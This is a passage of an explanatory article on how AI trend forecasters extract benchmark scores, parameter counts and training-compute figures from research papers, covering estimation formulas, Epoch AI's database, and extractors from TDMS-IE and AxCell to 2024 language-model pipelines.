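# Using AI tools to extract data from research papers for AI trend forecasts

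## What a trend projection needs from research papers

Trend extrapolation is a common way of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster gathers past measurements, such as the best score on a standard test in each year, plots them against time, fits a line and extends it into the future. Most of these measurements are published in research papers, technical reports and company announcements. For years people read these documents and typed the figures into tables by hand. Since 2023, language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, have increasingly been used to find, read and classify the documents. Whether they do this well enough depends on which figures the forecaster needs and how clearly papers report them.

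### From a fitted line to a date

Many of the quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, which makes a steepening curve on an ordinary graph and a straight line on a logarithmic one. So the forecaster fits

log10(y) = a + b·t

where y is the quantity, t is time in years, and a and b are the two numbers that bring the line as close as possible to the points. The slope b is the growth per year in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. Each further year multiplies y by 10^b, and y doubles every log10(2)/b years. The date at which the line reaches some threshold Y follows from solving for t:

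t = (log10(Y) − a) / b

Forecasters most often extend the trend in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the recent growth in training compute for the largest language models in three forms: 5 times a year, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. All three correspond to the same b, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and dividing the logarithm of 2 (0.301) by 0.70 gives a doubling time of 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

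In 2024 Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in late May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the two lines gave 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10^25, falls between them. The same lines also give a date for reaching a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act puts additional requirements on a model. GPT-3 was 1.52 orders of magnitude below that threshold, a gap that takes 2.5 years to close at the slower rate (December 2022) and 2.2 years at the faster one (August 2022). According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the first model at that scale was GPT-4, released three to seven months after those dates. Because both lines start from a single model, a GPT-3 figure that was half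 the true value would have made the predicted dates five or six months later.

Fitting a line to many points spreads that risk, but the projected date is still uncertain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) fitted such a line to the "time horizon" of AI agents, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes half the time. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031 for agents to reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours).

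Some quantities need a different curve. A test score in per cent cannot pass 100, but a rising straight line in the logarithm eventually will, so forecasters tend to use an S-shaped curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale, has risen by a constant 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a straight line fits the raw values. Whatever the curve, the documents need to supply a value and a date for each point, both defined the same way throughout.

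### The variables, and what makes each one ambiguous

A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is easy to copy but means little without its test conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same benchmark of puzzle-like games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two tests used different harnesses, the software that passes the task to the model and manages what it can remember between steps. Within the lower-scoring harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on the reasoning effort setting. The press then compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. A program that collects only the model, benchmark and score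 would make the same mistake because it doesn't record the harness.

How much the test setup affects a score depends on the kind of test. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The set of problems can also vary, as OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems for two of its models. Scores on multiple-choice tests vary less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, one model's average ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and sampling settings, which is within the noise for so few questions. Epoch AI also found that most developers' published GPQA scores agree closely with its own runs. One exception is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3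 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI could not explain the gap, because those who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's answers).

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most papers state how many there are, but a paper can give more than one correct count. *Register Always Matters* (2025), a study of training data, gives 1.71 billion for its models and then 1.82 billion "with embeddings", the tables that turn pieces of text into numbers. A mixture-of-experts model processes each piece of text with only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, so its total and active counts can differ far more. Calculating compute requires the active count.

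Training tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model processes during training. The unit can be ambiguous. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, describes the unit for language models as tokens in one place and as words in another. An English token is roughly three quarters of a word, so recording a word count as a token count understates the number of tokens by about a quarter. Repetition can cause a larger error, because a developer may train on the same text several times, and a paper may give either the size of the text or the total number of tokens processed. Some papers give neither, and the reader has to multiply the batch size (the tokens in one training step) by the number of steps.

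The largest mistakes involve chips. The models in *Register Always Matters* ran on 16 machines with 4 AMD MI250X cards each for about 84 hours. That makes 5,376 card-hours, but the paper gives 10,752 GPU hours because it counts each of the two processor dies on a card as a GPU. Multiplying 10,752 hours by the peak speed of a whole card therefore doubles the compute estimate. Totals can also mislead, because they may cover more than one model. In *Pythia* (2023), which presents language models in eight sizes, the largest model took 72,300 GPU hours. The paper lists 136,070 hours for one model of each size and, just below, 544,280 hours for all the training behind the paper, which included second versions and a complete retraining.

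A projection also needs papers to report the number format used in training. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a chip's peak speed depends on the format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that its developers trained for a week on one GPU. They didn't report the format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

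Even when a paper states a compute figure outright, what the figure counts can vary. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and others count them as two. If the model was built on an older one, the figure may or may not include the compute used to train the older model.

A projection also needs a date for each model, but a paper may have separate dates for its first preprint, revision and conference, and the developer may have announced the model at another time. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model. They could no longer access GPT-3, so they tested a later substitute and gave it GPT-3's date. Epoch AI enters the 15th when a source gives only the month, and 1 July when it gives only the year, according to *Records*, the page that defines its database's fields. If compute grows fivefold a year, an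 error of half a year in the date distorts the projection as much as an error in the compute value by a factor of 2.2.

### Extraction and estimation

Values enter a dataset through extraction or estimation. Extraction copies a value from a document into a record, which is one row containing the value and its unit, conditions, date and source. Estimation calculates a value that is not in the document from others that are. A language model can make errors in either. A checker can find an extraction error by comparing the record with the page, but that comparison may miss an estimation error, because the model may have copied every value correctly and made one poor assumption.

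For training compute, estimation is routine. Epoch AI enters the developer's figure where there is one and otherwise uses mainly two formulas. One counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more. The token count is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The formula suits ordinary "dense" language models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

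The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical peak performance that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Developers seldom report it, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

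Analysts can also use fallback methods, such as estimating compute from a training budget or from benchmark scores. To estimate it from scores, they fit curves of score against compute for models with known compute and read off the unknown value. Epoch AI warns users to drop such records from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume that relation. A dataset therefore has to store the method with each value. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* (2025) charts the same data and colours each point by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it.

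### Llama 2 70B, calculated twice

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is one of the few large models for which both formulas can start from published figures. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, give 70 billion parameters, 2.0 trillion training tokens and 1,720,320 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips. In the notes to its record, Epoch AI works the compute out both ways. By counting operations:

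6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

And from the hardware, with GPU hours in place of chips × time and 3,600 seconds to the hour:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × (311.84 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The results differ by 9%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.40 used for utilisation. The GPU hours come from the paper and the peak speed from the chip's specifications, but Touvron and colleagues' table of GPU hours has no column for utilisation, and the 40% is Epoch AI's assumption. The two results would match at 43.5%. The hardware formula gives 5.8 × 10^23 at 30% utilisation and 9.7 × 10^23 at 50%, the ends of the usual range. The other formula is also approximate, because it uses rounded inputs and leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of the text.

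The record lists 8.1 × 10^23, about midway between the two. It also lists a utilisation of 0.4191975017, which is 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the FLOP that the reported GPU hours would have delivered at a full 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The number of digits makes it look like a very careful measurement. Someone who took it as evidence and put it back into the hardware formula would get 8.1 × 10^23 again, and could mistake this for confirmation.

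The disagreement between the formulas hardly matters for a trend, because nine per cent is 0.036 orders of magnitude, or about 19 days of growth at 5 times a year. Misreading a paper can cause a much larger error. The last row of the same table in Touvron and colleagues gives 3,311,616 GPU hours, the total for all four sizes of Llama 2. Using that number in the formula nearly doubles the compute, to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and makes the model appear almost five months further along the trend. Confusing units can also cause large errors. Epoch AI's field for training time means wall-clock hours, 1,728 in this case, and a program that entered GPU hours there and then multiplied by the number of chips would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

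### How much of the record is empty

This kind of double check is possible for few models. Epoch AI publishes how many records have an entry for each field. This is field coverage, as distinct from coverage in the wider sense, which is the share of all real models that a dataset contains.

| Field | Records with an entry | Share of 3,731 models |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3,718 | 100% (rounded) |
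| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Hardware type | 1,199 | 32% |
| Hardware quantity | 860 | 23% |
| Passes over the training data | 809 | 22% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Batch size | 251 | 7% |
| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The page with these counts is undated, but Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists 3,545 models in the database on 13 June 2026, and its *AI scaling* lists over 3,700 in an update of 24 November 2026. The counts therefore date from the second half of 2026, most likely November.

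The hardware formula looks fragile because it needs four inputs, and the one developers report least, utilisation, has an entry in 63 of the records in the table. Almost every hardware estimate must therefore assume a value for it. This is one reason Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record.

The percentages are only a rough guide to what papers disclose. An entry can be an estimate, as with the utilisation of Llama 2, and an empty field may mean only that nobody has done the work yet. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff often add a compute estimate some time after they enter a model. This delay most affects the newest models, which are at the end of the trend line that the forecaster extrapolates. The database also has only 215 models from before 2010, according to *Inclusion*. Machine extraction could plausibly help with the backlog, but it can't supply numbers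 that developers never published.

### Scoring an extractor

Researchers test how well a program extracts data by comparing its output with a human-labelled set, documents that people have read and coded. They use four measures, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose a paper describes five models, and the human readers recorded four values for each (parameters, training tokens, chip type and number of chips), or 20 values in total. The program misses one model and returns records for the other four. These contain 16 values, 14 of them correct, and the two errors are in different records.

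Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, here 14 of 16, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of the values present that the program extracted correctly, here 14 of 20, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.875 × 0.70 / (0.875 + 0.70), or 0.78. Exact match is stricter and counts a record as correct only if every field tested is correct. Two of the four returned records pass, so exact match is 50%, or 40% if the missing fifth model counts as a failure. The same output can therefore score 87.5% or 40% depending on the measure, so a reported accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

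For training compute, exact match comes closest to what a forecaster needs, because both formulas multiply their inputs and one wrong input makes the product wrong. But none of the four measures accounts for the size of a mistake. If a developer used 1,024 chips, a program that returns 1,000 loses one point, and so does a program that returns 8 because it read the number of chips in one machine. On the trend's logarithmic scale, the first is off by 0.01 orders of magnitude and the second by 2.1. Mistakes as large as the second are enough to change the trend's slope if they cluster in some years.

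## 2018 to 2022: hand-built datasets and the first automatic extractors

The data for the first AI trend lines came from people who read papers one at a time. Three teams built datasets this way between 2018 and 2022, while two groups wrote programs to extract benchmark results from papers. Neither program collected training compute.

### Growth rates from 15 models and from 123

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, usually read as a doubling every two years, would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period. An earlier version of the announcement, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law, so a record that cites a web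 page also needs an access date.

The trend was based on 15 systems, according to Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). OpenAI's staff chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it, as described in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of the analysis with the chart and methods. They counted operations where they could. Otherwise they estimated compute from GPU time, usually assuming 33% utilisation, and in most cases confirmed the figure with the paper's authors.

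OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of 2 to 3, and its worked examples suggest that it did better. Five of them estimate compute both by counting operations and from GPU time, and the two results differ by 7% to 41%. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that begins the trend, counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and GPU time gave 5.0 × 10^17. In 2019 OpenAI added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012. It aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these older systems, because many of the papers left out details of the computers used.

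The extrapolation still failed quickly. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who added seven later models. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system of October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the factor would have been more than 500.

Sevilla and colleagues then collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They drew on literature reviews, older datasets, highly cited conference papers and the website Papers With Code. To qualify, a system generally had to learn from data, report experiments and improve on the best earlier results. It also had to be notable in some way, for instance through more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the researchers chose among those by judgement. Their fits gave very different growth rates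 depending on the period and the models:

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5 times |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31, all sizes | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 9.5 times |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93, all sizes | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 4.3 times |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular scale | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3 times |
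| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large scale | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3 times |

The second row covers roughly OpenAI's period with twice as many models, and its 3.7 months is close to OpenAI's 3.4. The two datasets overlap, so the check is only partly independent, but it suggests that OpenAI had read its papers well enough. The problem came from extending a five-year trend.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the slower growth afterwards. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a few companies may have started a separate series of very expensive models in late 2015, which OpenAI's trend line mixed with ordinary ones. They favour the second, partly because the largest models reflected a sharp break in funding. The evidence for it is thin, since they first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a numerical cut-off to match. A looser cut-off enlarged the group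 from 20 models to 32 and lengthened its doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but they still say they are not confident in the distinction.

The choice of papers also affects the slope. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger sample, with more little-cited papers describing cheap experiments, to show a shorter doubling time for recent years. Their sample favoured academic publications, which cover commercial systems poorly, and it excluded some papers because they didn't report basic facts such as training time.

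This dataset grew into the database that Epoch AI maintains today. Epoch AI's current growth rate for the largest language models is 5 times a year, half of OpenAI's roughly tenfold rate and about twice the table's rate of 2.3 for large-scale models. The models in the table included game-playing systems, so the populations differ. Over five years, compute would grow 100,000 times at OpenAI's rate, 3,125 times at Epoch AI's current rate and 64 times at the table's rate. These differences are larger than any plausible misreading of a single paper would cause. Other researchers nevertheless relied on OpenAI's early rate. In 2022, for example, Lohn and Musser used its 3.4-month doubling time to project training costs.

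### Most papers did not report their compute

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, studied how much extra compute it takes to lower a model's error rate. That requires a benchmark score and a compute figure for the same model. They searched the preprint repository arXiv for the names of tasks and benchmarks, analysed 1,058 papers, extracted the data by hand and cross-checked it against Papers With Code.

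Thompson and colleagues could read the date automatically, because a preprint's number contains the year and month of submission. But revised versions keep the same number, so a result that first appears in a later version gets too early a date. Their own example is the fifth version of a preprint, which they date to the month of the first.

Compute was much harder to find. The researchers looked for two measures: the operations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time. For English-to-German translation on the WMT 2014 benchmark, they found 184 papers and took 42 models from them. Four models had a figure for operations per pass and 13 had one for hardware burden. Two had both, and 27 had neither.

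Most other benchmarks had little data too. For SQuAD 1.1, a question-answering test, one model out of 60 had both measures. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, the researchers found no hardware-burden figures and dropped both benchmarks from the analysis. ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, supplied the most models with both measures, 35 out of 166. A speech-recognition benchmark had a higher share, 6 out of 16, but the researchers dropped it because too few papers gave details of their compute. Across all nine benchmarks, 62 of 609 models had both measures, or about 10%. Faster reading would not have raised that total, because the papers did not report the missing numbers.

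There were too few data points to tell which curve to extend. On ImageNet, a polynomial and an exponential curve fitted about equally well. Reaching an error rate of 5%, down from 11.5% at the time, would take 10^19 billion operations on the polynomial and 10^27 billion on the exponential. Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along existing lines would become unaffordable, which follows from either curve. But a forecaster who wanted a date for the 5% error rate would have had to choose between compute estimates that differed by a factor of 100 million.

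### How curators state uncertainty

OpenAI gave one error margin for its whole post-2012 dataset. Sevilla and colleagues included the margin in the fit by refitting the line 1,000 times to resampled data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by its own random factor between one half and two. They chose that range because two estimation methods had differed by about as much when applied to the same few papers. The procedure treats the errors as independent, so the interval would not reflect a wrong assumption about utilisation if it affected all the models from one period.

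Epoch AI instead gives each record a label that stands for a 90% interval, so the true value should lie within the stated factor nine times out of ten. The last column converts that factor into time on a trend that grows fivefold each year.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | Shift along the trend, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | The developer reported the value, or the estimate needs one mild assumption | 8 months |
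| Likely | 10 times | The source leaves a more important detail open | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 times | Hardware or training time is itself a guess within a credible range | 26 months |

The curator assigns a label by judging which parts of the estimate are uncertain and by how much. A value is Confident if the paper states it directly. A hardware estimate is also Confident if the paper gives the chip type, number of chips, training time, number format and utilisation. If utilisation is missing, the record usually stays Confident, because utilisation typically falls within a narrow range. An unreported number format can move a record to Likely, and Epoch AI gives MedBERT as an example.

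GPT-4 is the example for the Speculative label because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 in either direction gives a range of 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. Both earlier projections from GPT-3 fall well inside that range, but much less accurate projections would too, so their agreement with the GPT-4 estimate is weak evidence that the growth rates were right.

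The label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and it reflects the least certain value entered. A model with an exact parameter count and a guessed compute figure is labeled Speculative. Someone who studies only parameter counts and drops all Speculative records will therefore lose some accurate counts.

### TDMS-IE: matching a paper to a known benchmark

Extracting benchmark scores looked easier to automate than extracting compute figures, because authors usually print scores in tables. *Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards* (Hou, Jochim and colleagues at IBM, 2019) introduced TDMS-IE, a program that extracts result tuples, each consisting of a task, a dataset, a metric and a score. The first three identify a leaderboard, the ranking of all results on the same test.

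The program extracts the title, the abstract, sentences that seem to describe the experiments, and the tables' captions and column headers from a paper's PDF. It pairs this text with each of 77 known triples of task, dataset and metric, such as summarisation, Gigaword and ROUGE-2. For each pair, BERT, a language model of the time that the researchers had trained further on labelled papers, predicts whether the text implies that the paper reports a result for that triple. The model can learn abbreviations, for example that "Rg-2" in a table header means ROUGE-2.

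TDMS-IE looks for the score only among numbers in bold type, since authors tend to print their best results in bold. A second BERT model compares each bold number's caption and column headers with the dataset and metric, and the program keeps the number that matches best.

Hou and colleagues trained the program on 170 papers about language processing and tested it on 162 others. On test papers with at least one known triple, its F1 for the triples alone was 66.0%, a micro-average calculated from the pooled results of all those papers. When the extracted score also had to be right, F1 fell to 11.8% and precision to 10.8%, so about one extracted tuple in nine was correct.

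Many of the errors arose before any text reached BERT. The program that read tables from PDFs often missed bold type or attached the wrong headers. In a separate test, its F1 was only 43% for recovering a number together with its bold type, caption and both headers. The rule about bold type is also unreliable even when the table is read correctly. In ten papers the researchers checked, 5 of the 23 best results were not in bold, and some papers put the results of earlier methods in bold.

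A test on 3,855 older papers was closer to real use. The researchers picked ten leaderboards and checked the ten papers that the program matched to each with most confidence. Fewer than half of these 100 papers belonged on the leaderboard they were matched to, and only five had the right score. Most of the wrong matches were papers on the right task that used a different dataset. For English-to-French translation on WMT 2014, nine out of ten were wrong, typically because the paper used the 2012 version or translated into German. A trend line built from such output would combine scores from different tests.

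### AxCell: reading the table cell by cell

Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, avoided the PDF problem by using LaTeX, the source code in which most machine-learning authors write their papers. It marks the boundaries of every table cell, and more than 90% of the arXiv papers they considered had it. AxCell then works in five steps:

1. It sorts tables into those with main results, those that compare variants of the authors' own method, and irrelevant ones such as lists of settings.
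2. It labels each non-numeric cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a model from another paper, or something else. To do this it searches the paper for sentences that mention the cell's content. It hides the name itself, so that the classifier learns from the wording around it and doesn't memorise famous names.
3. For each number it gathers the labelled cells in the same row and column, the caption, the sentences that refer to the table, the abstract and the full text.
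4. It looks in this material for words that point to a known leaderboard and calculates which one they make most probable. A word that fits few datasets counts for more than one that fits many.
5. It drops doubtful matches and results from other papers, and keeps only the best score for each leaderboard.

In step 4 AxCell uses a standard method called naive Bayes, which treats each piece of evidence as independent:

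P(leaderboard | evidence) ∝ P(leaderboard) × P(evidence 1 | leaderboard) × P(evidence 2 | leaderboard) × …

The words "SST-2", "binary" and "polarity", for example, all count as evidence for the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The calculation also allows for the probability that a word appears for another reason, which depends on whether the word is in the table, the caption or elsewhere in the paper.

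AxCell reached an F1 of 25.8% for complete tuples on the papers in Hou and colleagues' dataset that had LaTeX available, compared with 7.5% for TDMS-IE. The two systems were nearly level on the triples without scores, at 61.9% and 59.2%. So the gain came mainly from picking the right number, and some of it surely reflects the cleaner input. On a larger test set from Papers With Code, AxCell had an F1 of 28.7%, with 37.4% precision and 23.2% recall. Its weakest step was labelling the table cells.

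### Why a fixed list of benchmarks was a problem

Both programs choose from a list, so they cannot return a benchmark that is missing from it. AxCell's list had 3,445 leaderboards, compared with 77 in TDMS-IE, but only 2,802 of the 5,406 results in the Papers With Code test set belonged to leaderboards on the list. AxCell's recall of 23.2% covers only those 2,802 results. Measured against all 5,406, it found about 12%.

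AxCell needs no retraining when an entry is added to the list, and TDMS-IE could recognise triples that had not appeared in its training papers, with an F1 of 54.9%. Someone still has to notice each new benchmark and add its name, which Kardas and colleagues acknowledged becomes difficult at the rate researchers publish.

Gaps in the data matter most to a forecaster when they depend on the date of the papers. In Hou and colleagues' test on papers from 2010 to 2015, the program matched fewer papers because many of the 77 triples involved datasets that did not exist until after 2015. When applied to later papers, a fixed list misses the benchmarks that researchers introduce once models have mastered the old ones, so the most recent part of the trend has the fewest records.

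Even if AxCell had made no errors, it would have given forecasters only part of the data they needed. It kept one score per leaderboard and did not record test conditions, and Kardas and colleagues left details such as model architecture to future work.

### Papers With Code

Papers With Code was a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and collected their results in leaderboards that users filled in. Much of the work in this period depended on it. Thompson and colleagues checked their readings of papers against it, Sevilla and colleagues used it to find models, and Epoch AI still lists it as a source for its database. Kardas and colleagues took their large test set from the site's labelling tool, and the site used AxCell to help people enter results.

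AxCell was far more useful in that role than one would expect from its F1 score. A person pointed to a table cell and AxCell proposed five leaderboards. When it was given tables that people had already labelled correctly and hand-made lists of evidence words, AxCell included the right leaderboard among the five for 85% of speech-recognition results and 97% of results in semantic segmentation (assigning each pixel of an image to an object). Its first choice was right for 76% and 77%, respectively. The person still decided which number to enter, which was the step the automatic extractors did worst.

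However, the leaderboards had gaps. Kardas and colleagues describe manual entry as laborious and prone to omissions and misreported results, and the paper introducing SciLead, a later hand-checked dataset, also criticised community leaderboards as incomplete. If an extractor finds a result that a volunteer overlooked, its correct answer is scored as an error. Cross-checking against the site is also less reliable when a paper's authors entered the result themselves, because they may have copied the same mistake into both places.

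Papers With Code closed in 2025. The datasets that drew on it still contain its entries, but their curators now have to correct any errors in those entries by going back to the papers.

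## 2023 and 2024: language models read tables and charts

TDMS-IE and AxCell were trained for a single task and could only return benchmarks from a fixed list. With a general language model, the user pastes in part of a paper and adds a schema, which lists the fields to fill in and sets the format of the answer. The model writes the values as text, so it can return benchmarks that aren't on any list. A user who also wants the number of parameters or the test conditions can add a field to the schema, whereas AxCell would have needed a new component and new training data.

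In tests published in 2024, the better models usually named the benchmark correctly but often returned the wrong score. Recovering numbers that appear only in charts is a separate problem. The best-known attempt to do this for an AI paper, also in 2024, used an ordinary script.

### One results table, step by step

Take an invented paper about named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its main table gives F1 scores on CoNLL-2003, a benchmark with an English and a German part:

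| Model | English, development set | English, test set | German, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tagger (scores from its own paper) | – | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| Our tagger, small | 94.1 | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| Our tagger, large | 94.7 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

Researchers use the development set, also called the validation set, to tune a model and the test set for the final measurement. A leaderboard needs two records from this table: 91.6 for English and 79.4 for German. Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Performance Tracking*, describe a typical pipeline for getting them:

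1. **Get the text.** A program downloads the paper's LaTeX source or parses its PDF. Şahinuç and colleagues parsed PDFs. In print, the table above would probably have nested headers, with "English" spanning two columns and "dev" and "test" below it. If the parser loses the upper row, nothing shows which language a column belongs to.
2. **Select the table.** The program cuts the text into passages of 2,000 characters and converts each passage and table into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks those closest to the query "Main task, datasets and evaluation metrics". If this search misses the results table, the model never sees the scores.
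3. **Send the prompt.** The prompt asks for the task, dataset, metric and result, and only for the best results of the paper's own methods. It requires the answer in JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields that other programs can read.
4. **Collect the records.** For the invented paper, a correct answer contains the two records with 91.6 and 79.4.
5. **Normalise the names.** One paper may write "name tagging" where another has "named entity recognition". The program sends the model each extracted name together with a list of standard names, and the model picks the match. A separate script converts scores such as 0.916 to percentages.
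6. **Merge across papers.** The program groups all records that share a task, dataset and metric, and ranks them by score.

A sample leaderboard from Şahinuç and colleagues has three papers on the English part of CoNLL-2003, with scores of 91.85, 91.26 and 91.21, a range of 0.64 points. If a model took the development score of 94.7 from the invented table, the extracted score would be 3.1 points too high and the paper would wrongly lead that ranking. If it took 91.2 from the first row, it would credit the paper with someone else's result and date that result too late. Both numbers are in the table, so a check that only confirms the number appears in the paper would accept either one.

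### An extractor that seldom saw the scores

Kabongo and D'Souza (2024) tried the approach with a small model in *Instruction Finetuning for Leaderboard Generation from Empirical AI Research*. They took FLAN-T5 Large, a 780-million-parameter Google model that could already follow instructions, and trained it further on 7,987 papers with results in Papers With Code and 4,401 papers without any, for which the correct answer was "unanswerable". The test set had 241 papers with results and 548 without.

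The model distinguished the two kinds of paper about 96% of the time. It did much worse at filling in the fields:

| Field | F1, exact wording | F1, partial match allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Task | about 36% | about 55% |
| Metric | about 24% | about 36% |
| Dataset | about 12% | about 23% |
| Score | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

Kabongo and D'Souza tried 15 wordings of the request, and the results hardly changed. The result for scores was near zero because the model's input usually left them out. The model could process only 512 tokens at a time, a small part of a paper, so the researchers gave it the same kind of condensed version that TDMS-IE had used. As a result, the model learned to produce numbers that weren't in the text it was given. The near-zero result therefore shows little about how well language models read tables.

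The labels caused errors too. They came from Papers With Code, and some described results unrelated to the paper. The researchers also had not normalised the dataset names, so a model that used a different name for the right dataset was marked wrong.

The model's overall F1 of 18% isn't comparable to AxCell's 25.8%, although Kabongo and D'Souza call it competitive. The 18% matches the plain average of the four fields' F1 scores, whereas AxCell's 25.8% counted only complete tuples with the right score. On AxCell's measure, the new model would have scored close to zero.

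### SciLead: the right benchmark with the wrong number

Şahinuç and colleagues built their own human-labelled set because community leaderboards had gaps and errors. For one 2018 paper with six results, Papers With Code lacked three and had the wrong dataset for a fourth. The new set, SciLead, covers 43 papers on language processing. The researchers recorded all 138 combinations of task, dataset and metric in these papers, with the best result that each paper's own method achieved. They then built leaderboards for the 27 combinations that at least three papers shared.

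They ran the pipeline with four language models and compared them with AxCell, which needs LaTeX, so they tested it on only 36 of the papers. The table gives F1 in per cent for the easiest version of the test, in which the model had a complete list of standard names to choose from:

| Model | Task | Dataset | Metric | Score | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 55.3 |
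| Llama 3 70B | 89.7 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 44.0 | 30.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88.3 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 43.1 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.0 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 27.1 | 11.8 |
| AxCell | 63.3 | 44.2 | 59.0 | 26.2 | 19.3 |

Llama 3 was as good as GPT-4 Turbo at naming the benchmark. When the extracted score didn't have to be correct, Llama 3's F1 was 74.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. When the score did have to be correct, Llama 3's F1 fell by 44 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by about 17. Testing only on names would therefore have favored Llama 3, even though it was worse at extracting the scores used in trend projections.

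The score column also slightly overstates accuracy, because a number counts as correct if it matches any result in the paper, even if the model attached it to the wrong dataset. This is one reason complete records score lower than any single field.

To find the causes, Şahinuç and colleagues looked at the five papers on which GPT-4 Turbo had extracted scores worst, and sorted 58 errors:

- In 19 cases (33%), the model took a number from the wrong place in the tables. It missed the best result, for example, or swapped development and test scores.
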